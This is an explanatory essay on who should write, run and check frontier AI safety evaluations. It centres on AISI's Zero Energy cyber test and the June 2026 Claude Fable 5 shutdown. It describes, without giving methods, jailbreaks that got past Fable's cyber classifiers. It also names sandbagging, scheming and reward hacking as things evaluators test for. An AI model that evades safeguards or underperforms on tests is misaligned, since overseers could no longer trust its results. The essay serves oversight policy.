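# Who designs and verifies AI safety evaluations when developers and licensing authorities have different interests

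## What a safety evaluation is and what each party stands to lose

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an artificial intelligence model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, or whether its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures, such as a filter on requests, meant to stop people from using the model for harm. Companies and governments run these tests mainly on the most capable new models, often before release. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what restrictions.

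The developer is the company that trains the model and wants to release it. A licensing authority is a public body that can permit, delay or withdraw a release, either because a law gives it that power or because companies in practice cannot go ahead without its approval, as Anthropic found in the June 2026 dispute over its model Claude Fable 5. An outside evaluator is any other person or organisation that tests the model or checks someone else's tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts as an outside evaluator here because, although it belongs to a government, it tests models by agreement with developers and cannot block a release.

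A test goes wrong when the testers judge a dangerous model safe (a false pass) or a safe model dangerous (a false fail).

### One evaluation from start to finish

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of a cyberattack test called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never got in. The test is a good example to follow because AISI documented its choices unusually well.

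A safety evaluation starts with choosing a danger to test for. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, describes concentrating on the risks with the greatest potential for harm, then mapping a pathway from something the model can do to damage in the world. The pathway behind Zero Energy was an AI agent that attacks a company by itself. A model that helps a mediocre human hacker become a good one is a different pathway and needs a different test. Zorz (2026) points out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI did not measure that kind of help. The evaluation therefore could not show whether the models pose that danger.

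For the tasks, AISI and the security firm SpecterOps built the network of a fictional research company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login credentials. Its only instruction was to take control of the research systems by recovering the administrator's password hash, the scrambled form in which a computer stores a password. AISI had planted a weak route into its earlier test networks but not into this one. But no security staff were watching, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly inside the simulation.

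Details like these can decide the outcome. Irregular, another outside evaluator, also tested GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The same model then took over a hardened network in all 11 of AISI's completed runs. These findings can both be right, because "hardened" is a broad term and the two organisations built different targets. But people arguing for or against the model's release could each cite an accurate finding that supports their side.

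Then someone has to set the threshold, the result at which a model counts as too dangerous to release without further measures. In this case the developer had set it. OpenAI puts a model in its top "Critical" tier for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. The burden of proof matters as much as the wording. OpenAI's early judgement was that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which is a much easier condition to meet than showing that the model had reached it. Anyone who sets a threshold after seeing the results can choose one that suits them. AISI's stated aim is to define in advance which results would cross a threshold.

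Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do, through better prompts, extra training, software tools or a bigger budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. The cap keeps results comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the cap, and all six every time without it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 73.1 million tokens. The cap would have ended that run about 3% of the way through, and a reader who saw only the score would have thought the model much weaker than it is. Testers can also overstate what a model can do by tuning their prompts on the same tasks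 they later score, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

Whoever runs the test also has to choose its conditions. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so it tested what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them. Testing the safeguards themselves is a separate task that often involves jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to act against its safeguards. OpenAI reports that, in its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A developer that looks only at refusals will therefore consider a model fairly well-behaved even when an authority that looks only at capability finds it alarming.

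Other conditions biased the Zero Energy result in both directions. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, but they had no internet access throughout, a limit a real attacker would not accept. Safety precautions may make a test less realistic, but there is reason to be cautious about internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier cyber test in which agents acted against real people, after which the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls. Results can also depend on which version of a model is tested. A later checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's range "Cooling Tower", which the checkpoint AISI tested before release had not solved.

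Scoring takes judgement even on this task, where a model either recovers the hash or does not. GPT-6 Astra's record is 11 out of 11 or 11 out of 12, depending on whether one counts a run that an infrastructure fault cut short. The Mythos checkpoint solved Cooling Tower in 3 out of 10 attempts, which is a low average but a good result for an attacker who can try again. Repeated attempts also matter when interpreting the refusal rate. If every jailbreak attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, eight attempts would give about even odds of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may ban the account first, but a high average refusal rate can still hide a weak defence. Open-ended answers require more judgement. AISI has a second language model grade them against experts' rubrics and calibrates the grades against human scores.

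Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that the evaluation results are "a floor, not a ceiling", and its warning that they do not show whether a model could avoid detection on a live, defended network. A developer will stress that the test had no defenders, while an authority will stress that the results are a floor, and perhaps that the median price per break-in was $168. AISI concluded that the results support the Critical rating OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra.

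The last choice is what to publish and when. AISI's report came out two weeks after OpenAI's own document on the model. AISI is a public body, but many outside evaluators work under contract, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Time pressure alone can make a test less thorough. By AISI's early estimates, a light automated round takes one to two weeks with reporting, and the deepest expert testing takes several weeks. To limit last-minute improvisation, AISI writes its methods and drafts its report before it receives the model.

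### What each party gains and loses

After a false fail, the developer loses revenue and time, and competitors who are not waiting gain an advantage. After a false pass, it can face lawsuits and lose customers and its reputation, but much of the damage from, say, a wave of cyberattacks would fall on people who never dealt with the company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applies a point from the economics of safety regulation, that whoever runs a risky activity knows most about the risk but may still invest too little in understanding or reducing it. Outside testing also carries risks for the developer, even when the model is fine. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists the exposure of trade secrets and the chance that evaluators uncover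 something legally or publicly embarrassing.

A developer can also benefit from a finding of danger, because it advertises the model's power. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described the model's cyber abilities as dangerous enough to need an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, and that some of them pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The most flattering result for a developer is probably that its model is powerful and its safeguards are good enough for release.

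A licensing authority, by contrast, has more to lose from a false pass than from a false fail. A false pass may produce identifiable victims and an inquiry into who approved the model. A false fail may delay a useful product or prevent a discovery, but those losses are dispersed and hard to trace, and they fall mostly on the developer and its customers. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason, apart from any concern for safety, to be stricter than the public interest requires.

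Authorities also have interests that have little to do with safety. The US government uses the models it reviews. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. Soon afterwards, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* describes both security concerns and officials' belief that Anthropic was short of computing power. Anthropic replied, in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that "compute is not a constraint". The security worry was reasonable, but a government that shares a limited supply with other customers has a second reason to keep those customers few, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason led it to oppose the plan.

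Politics can also affect officials' decisions more directly. In August 2026, a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which the Pentagon had made after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes the ruling that the government may not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views". The case did not concern a safety evaluation, so it is not evidence that anyone has rigged one, but it gives developers reason to ask whether anything besides safety might influence an official who can stop a release.

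The outside evaluator depends on access, income and reputation, and protecting one can put another at risk. Passing an unsafe model can ruin its reputation if the mistake comes to light, while failing a model, even correctly, can lose it the next contract. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators have an incentive to be lenient when developers can shop around among them. The pressure need not be financial. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a 2026 framework for analysing evaluation infrastructure, notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access to them or facing legal threats. An evaluator that depends on public attention or grants may instead be tempted to favour the more alarming interpretation of its results.

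Public evaluators can also lose access to models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI could do little about it because it tests only what developers agree to provide.

### Why honest parties still disagree

Suppose now that nobody cheats. The test is over, and the developer and the authority agree that the model is dangerous with probability *p*. Let *H* be the loss from releasing a dangerous model and *D* the loss from holding back a safe one. Releasing the model carries an expected loss of *pH*. Holding it back carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*D*. Release is worthwhile only if *pH* < (1 − *p*)*D*, which rearranges to:

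*p* < *D* / (*D* + *H*)

Suppose *D* is 1 for both sides. An authority that counts the harm to everyone might put *H* at 99, so it would oppose release when the probability of danger is above 1%. A developer that bears only a small part of that harm might put *H* at 9, which raises the threshold to 10%. If a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, the authority's expected loss is 4.95 from release and 0.95 from delay, while the developer's is 0.45 from release and 0.95 from delay. The authority would therefore delay the model and the developer would release it, even though both believe the same report. They will disagree in the same way about every model with a probability of danger between 1% and 10%.

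The figures are invented, but the gap can arise even if the developer isn't callous, because each side's limit depends only on the ratio of *H* to *D*. If both sides put *H* at 99 but the developer weighs delay eleven times as heavily as the authority does, the developer's limit is 11/110, again 10%.

A better test can reduce the disagreement. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, and the test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. A model that passes still has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, which is inside the disputed range. If the test catches 98% and still fails 10% of safe models, the chance after a pass drops to about 0.25%, and both sides would release. But testers can usually catch more dangerous models simply by lowering the threshold for a fail, which also fails more safe ones. An authority with *H* at 99 will lower the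 threshold much further than a developer with *H* at 9. Their different stakes therefore affect the choice of tasks and threshold as well as the final decision, so even honest designers on the two sides will write different tests.

The choice is also rarely between unrestricted release and no release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. If measures like these removed two thirds of the harm, the authority's *H* would fall from 99 to 33 and its risk limit would rise to about 2.9%. It could then accept the model with the 2.4% risk, which it would otherwise have refused.

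### Writing, running and checking

All of this assumed an agreed *p*, but in practice somebody controls the process that produces it. Arguments about "who should test AI" tend to merge three jobs. The first is writing the test, which includes picking the danger and setting the threshold. The second is running it on the model. The third is checking whether the run matched its description and whether the conclusion follows. With Zero Energy, AISI wrote the tasks and ran them, OpenAI had written the threshold, and AISI's result then served as a check on OpenAI's own rating.

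A developer could also run a test that a government wrote, or an outside evaluator could review the records of a test that the developer wrote and ran. Objections differ by job. For example, a company may doubt that officials have the skill to write a good cyber test, but not that they can check the company's own test. Deciding on release is a separate job. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators' findings to be "evidence, not verdicts", with regulators and courts deciding what follows from them.

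In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues distinguish between developing, conducting and interpreting an evaluation, and explain why these jobs overlap. Interpreting a score can require detailed knowledge of how someone built the test. Eliciting a model's abilities by hand often takes repeated trials on that particular model, so the people who write that part of a test may need as much access as the people who run it. A checker who doubts that the developer tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities may be able to settle the question only by getting access to the model and trying.

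## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department issued an order that led the company to switch the model off for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic and the Trump administration disagreed about how much that mattered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict a model.

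### Anthropic's claims at launch

Anthropic launched one model in two versions on 9 June. Vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defenders of critical software, got Mythos 5, which had its cyber safeguards lifted. The public got Fable 5, which had extra classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and replies. When a classifier flagged something about cybersecurity, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Nobody disputed that the underlying model was dangerous, so the case for a public release depended largely on how hard the classifiers were to bypass.

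Anthropic's launch post reported that an external bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives details that make this less impressive. Testers spent the roughly 1,000 hours making about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not on Fable itself. Two of those attempts succeeded, each on a single task. People attacking Fable directly made 2,000 submissions without success, but they could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind, and it completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8. These results are good evidence that Fable was much harder to misuse than its predecessor, but weaker evidence about what a determined expert could do.

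The most worrying result came from AISI, which tested the final launch version of the safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to longer tasks. It sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get a complete one. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model. It also warned against judging the safeguards' strength by the time taken, because it had been adapting its methods to a new kind of test. In its launch post, Anthropic summarized all this as AISI having "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak.

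Another outside partner, which Anthropic did not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on the same safeguards, and Fable complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn requests. The results most likely differ because AISI's testers invented a new technique.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to hold up for several days under continuous attack by top experts, and it planned to detect and shut down whatever got through. It had not promised that the safeguards were unbreakable.

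### From Amazon's finding to the shutdown

Amazon told Anthropic about its finding first. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

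The administration already distrusted Anthropic when it received the calls, partly because of the Pentagon dispute. The company had also added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that officials had approved for access to Mythos, and officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

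Officials say they spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" without explaining it. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before the company could give any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

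US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for all users. The NSA also lost access to Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable.

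The legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Export-control experts told Reuters that the rules do not cover remote access, which is how people use these models. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", but Anthropic complied with it.

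### The dispute over the evidence

The administration said Anthropic had refused to fix a serious vulnerability. The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico report, quotes a White House official who said that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings, that officials felt they had "proof", and that export controls were "a last resort". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* goes further, describing a workaround that, if the report is right, gave anyone who knew it the full cyber abilities of Mythos, the more advanced model.

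In his letter, Lutnick also mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, although it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it.

Even without the China suspicion, the administration had a reasonable case for a pause. Anthropic had argued that Mythos-class hacking skills were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. If a credible tester reports a gap in those safeguards, an official worried that an unsafe model has passed testing will want it offline while someone investigates, whatever that costs a company that has just filed to go public.

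Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report that it believed lay behind the order. By the company's account, the researchers had asked the model to do what looked like ordinary defensive work on a particular codebase, and the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model over a finding like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

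Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gives a fuller technical defence. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's 12 June statement had left out the exploit code, which was the most alarming part of Amazon's report.

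Anthropic also explained that it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. In its view, Amazon's technique only got requests within that margin through. This helps explain why the two sides described the same event so differently. An official who has heard that the safeguards block cyber requests would see any request that gets through as a failure, while Anthropic expected some requests in the margin to get through.

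The comparison with weaker models shows only that this particular output gave an attacker little that was new. The flaws in the demonstration were too easy to reveal the difference between Fable and a much weaker model, so the comparison doesn't show what the same technique would produce on harder code. A better test would apply the technique to software whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find. If Fable found them, the administration's alarm would look justified, and if the technique triggered the classifiers, Anthropic's description of a narrow bypass would hold. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities, but neither its post nor the officials who spoke to reporters described a test of this kind.

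The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says the company's opening position was "no, we're not going to do anything". A source close to Anthropic denies that it refused to resolve the issue. According to the Politico report, Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to pulling the model, which fits both accounts. Under a 90-minute deadline, officials could easily have taken that for a refusal, and Anthropic could well have thought it was asking for the minimum it needed to respond.

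### The people who had read the report

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and has held government advisory roles, to review Amazon's report. According to Fortune (2026), she found the bypass easy to perform but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

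Her opinion deserves some weight because she had read the document and has long experience with vulnerability reports. But Anthropic chose her, and officials were unlikely to accept her as a referee. Axios reports that the administration saw the security expert Anthropic enlisted as a "radical Democrat".

More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and the number later passed 100. According to Techzine, Moussouris said she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's findings. The letter is therefore better evidence of what security professionals thought of the policy than of how serious the bypass was. The NSA's reading is also limited as evidence, but for a different reason, because the public learned of it only from officials defending the order.

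Amazon had conflicting interests in the dispute. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, so the shutdown cost it money. It also develops competing models, so it stood to gain from a rival's trouble. As a Glasswing partner and a large cloud company, it had ordinary security reasons to look for weaknesses. None of the reporting establishes that commercial rivalry influenced the warning, and Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. The problem was that nobody had appointed Amazon as an evaluator or set rules for what it should do with a finding. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

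### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by the Sunday, and by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build such guardrails, so requiring them for release would have kept Fable offline indefinitely.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed about 100 organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. That makes sense if the main concern was who could use the model, since the government could vet those organisations but not the public.

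The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how often other jailbreaks succeed. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it did not publish a rate, so outsiders cannot judge whether the added protection justifies the extra false alarms.

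When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 handles it instead, and Opus 4.8 is one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the classifier did little to reduce the danger in the case that Amazon demonstrated. It would do more on harder code, where Fable's extra skill matters, but Anthropic published no results for that case.

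The Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong", but its summary of the government test gives no methods or numbers. The result is still awkward for the administration because it covers the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick issued his order. Those safeguards could have been very strong overall and still had a gap worth closing, but that doesn't explain why the whole model had to be withdrawn to close it.

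Lutnick said of the settlement that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, he wrote in his second letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach "volatile".

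### What the parties had not agreed beforehand

Before the launch, nobody had settled which test result would justify taking Fable down. Sources close to Anthropic say the government explicitly approved the release. Sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear Fable would be the first test case for a new executive order on reviewing advanced models. Both accounts may be true, but neither includes a threshold for passing. Anthropic had judged its safeguards by whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak and how much effort that took, and by that standard Amazon's finding was minor. If the standard was that nobody should get past the safeguards at all, Fable had failed before it launched, because the system card already described successful jailbreaks.

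AISI's result shows especially clearly that there was no agreed measure of severity. Going by the published descriptions, AISI's jailbreak was more serious than Amazon's, because it got the model to help with exploitation and sometimes with several steps of an attack. Anthropic published AISI's result on launch day and the release went ahead, but three days later Amazon's finding, which appears milder, stopped it. Officials may have known something about Amazon's finding that they have not made public. If not, the difference was that it reached the Treasury Secretary from the head of a very large company, when the administration already distrusted Anthropic. Anthropic, Amazon and others have since begun drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks.

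The threshold for government involvement was just as vague. An administration official told Axios that any model at "Mythos level or above" would have to go through the administration, but did not say how that level would be measured. Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 in the lower of the two cyber-risk tiers in its own framework. Someone familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Before the end of the month, OpenAI had limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

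The parties also had different evidence. Anthropic had a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but the government had not confirmed this in writing. Officials had the NSA's assessment and whatever evidence lay behind the suspicion about China. If the parties had privately shared the exact prompts, outputs and affected code, both could have repeated the experiment within hours without revealing the method to attackers.

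There was also no judge whom both sides had reason to trust. The NSA had reportedly wanted controls before Amazon made its finding, Anthropic had chosen Moussouris, and AISI belonged to a foreign government. CAISI had the skills and could get access, but it is part of the department that issued the order, so to find in Anthropic's favour it would have had to contradict its own secretary. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Both sides therefore agreed that someone should have the power to stop a model, but they had no shared way to establish the facts for deciding when to use it.

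## The case for tests written and run by developers

The case for letting developers write and run safety evaluations starts with their access and expertise. In June, for example, Anthropic could have found out faster than anyone else what Amazon's technique would get Fable to produce on harder code, because it had the model, the classifiers and the people who had built both.

A developer knows what data it used to train its model, so it can judge whether a high score on a biology test reflects skill or questions the model has seen before. Its staff have usually spent months learning which prompts and tools get the best performance from the model, while an outside team may have a few weeks. The developer is also the one that can fix a flaw when a test exposes it. For example, Anthropic had to train the new classifier for Fable, although the Commerce Department could force the model offline.

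Some tests also need more computing power than outsiders can get. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and alter, it tried to retrain them to be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity, to find out whether a malicious user could. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise for this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. Over several weeks the assessors saw records of the test runs and details of the retraining. OpenAI changed its procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. An outside team with a smaller budget would probably have retrained the models less effectively, which would have made them look safer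 than they were.

Developers can also test earlier, at each checkpoint during training, when changing course is still fairly easy. By the time an authority examines a model just before release, the company's staff may have been using it for weeks, and some dangers, such as a model that undermines the people supervising it, can cause harm inside the company.

The last advantage is secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Each additional organisation that holds a working jailbreak is another place someone could steal it from. This is a good argument for keeping the jailbreak private, but a much weaker one for withholding the threshold, the number of attempts or the score.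 A developer that controls the whole process also decides which details count as dangerous.

### What outsiders would do

Nearly everyone who favors developer-run tests still accepts a role for outsiders. The most careful account of that role is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers. The paper treats outside work as an addition to a company's internal testing, not a replacement for it, and divides outside work into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

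Confirmation means checking how the developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow. If a company reports that its model falls just short of the threshold for doing AI research by itself, an assessor could rerun those tests with the same prompts and scoring. This might reveal a programming error or a result that changes with small differences in wording. The assessor could instead study the tests' design without running the model. Many cyber tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model searches for a hidden piece of text on a practice system. A reviewer might ask whether these measure attacking skill or only puzzle-solving. A broader review checks the reasoning from the results to the release decision for mistakes, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

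The Forum acknowledges the limits of these methods. Rerunning a test exactly requires a nearly identical model and full records of the original procedure, which are often hard to get. A design review can't catch mistakes made while running the test. A review of the overall argument relies on documents that describe how safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they work under attack. An assessor who could use all three methods would cover many of these gaps, but the developer decides how many to allow.

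In robustness work, outsiders test the same safety claims with their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. In supplementation, the outsider provides the developer with expertise or extra staff. A biosecurity specialist who helps a company design a better test does useful work, but she does it as a contractor, and it shouldn't count as a check on the company. A developer can truthfully call both kinds of work external testing, so readers learn little from the label alone.

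The Forum's report also suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far below a dangerous threshold, but that models near or above one might benefit from robustness testing as well. Fable 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra both belong to the second group. The industry's own report therefore gives a reason for outsiders to use their own tests on the models that developers and governments disagree about, though it leaves the timing and depth of that testing to the developer.

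### OpenAI's external testing

OpenAI's practice roughly follows the same division. Its 2025 account describes independent evaluations, reviews of method like the one for gpt-oss, and "probing" by subject experts. For GPT-5, outside groups used their own methods to test hacking, laboratory planning, long stretches of unsupervised work and scheming (pursuing hidden aims). OpenAI gave them early checkpoints and, when a test required it, versions with fewer safeguards. Some groups also saw the model's written reasoning, which can reveal sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). For the expert probing, biology specialists tried their own scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, and scored how much it would help someone like them compared with a novice.

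OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, never makes payment depend on the result, and reviews and approves what assessors publish. Under these terms, even an honest and skilled assessor can have little say over which questions get asked.

The company went further on 16 November 2026, when it announced that staff from four organisations would work inside it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's project is confirmation, since *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating at the task). Apollo Research's project is closer to robustness testing, because Apollo is asking its own question. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team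 of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them, during training and in use inside the company. Apollo also secured the right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work, which should help readers judge how much a clean result is worth.

Critics thought the programme fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors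 can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is pleased that the company voluntarily chose credible partners, but says clearly that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

The complaint about conversations matters because confirmation works only if the checker can learn about tests that the developer ran but left out of its report. The documents a company chooses to hand over are unlikely to reveal those tests, but an engineer might mention one in conversation. When METR reviewed a 2025 pilot risk report by Anthropic, it had access to unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, and it tried to mark the conclusions that depended on evidence the public could not see.

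### State laws that require disclosure

California and New York have passed laws that leave testing to developers and require them to tell the public what they did. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law defines catastrophic risk in broad terms as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for such risks, assesses its models and uses outside assessors. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders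 were involved.

The law doesn't prescribe a test or a failing score. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that it had used no outside assessors. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own published framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But a company liable for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less. Publication discourages this, because rivals, journalists and legislators can see when a framework is vague, but no one can fine a company for vagueness alone if it has covered the required topics.

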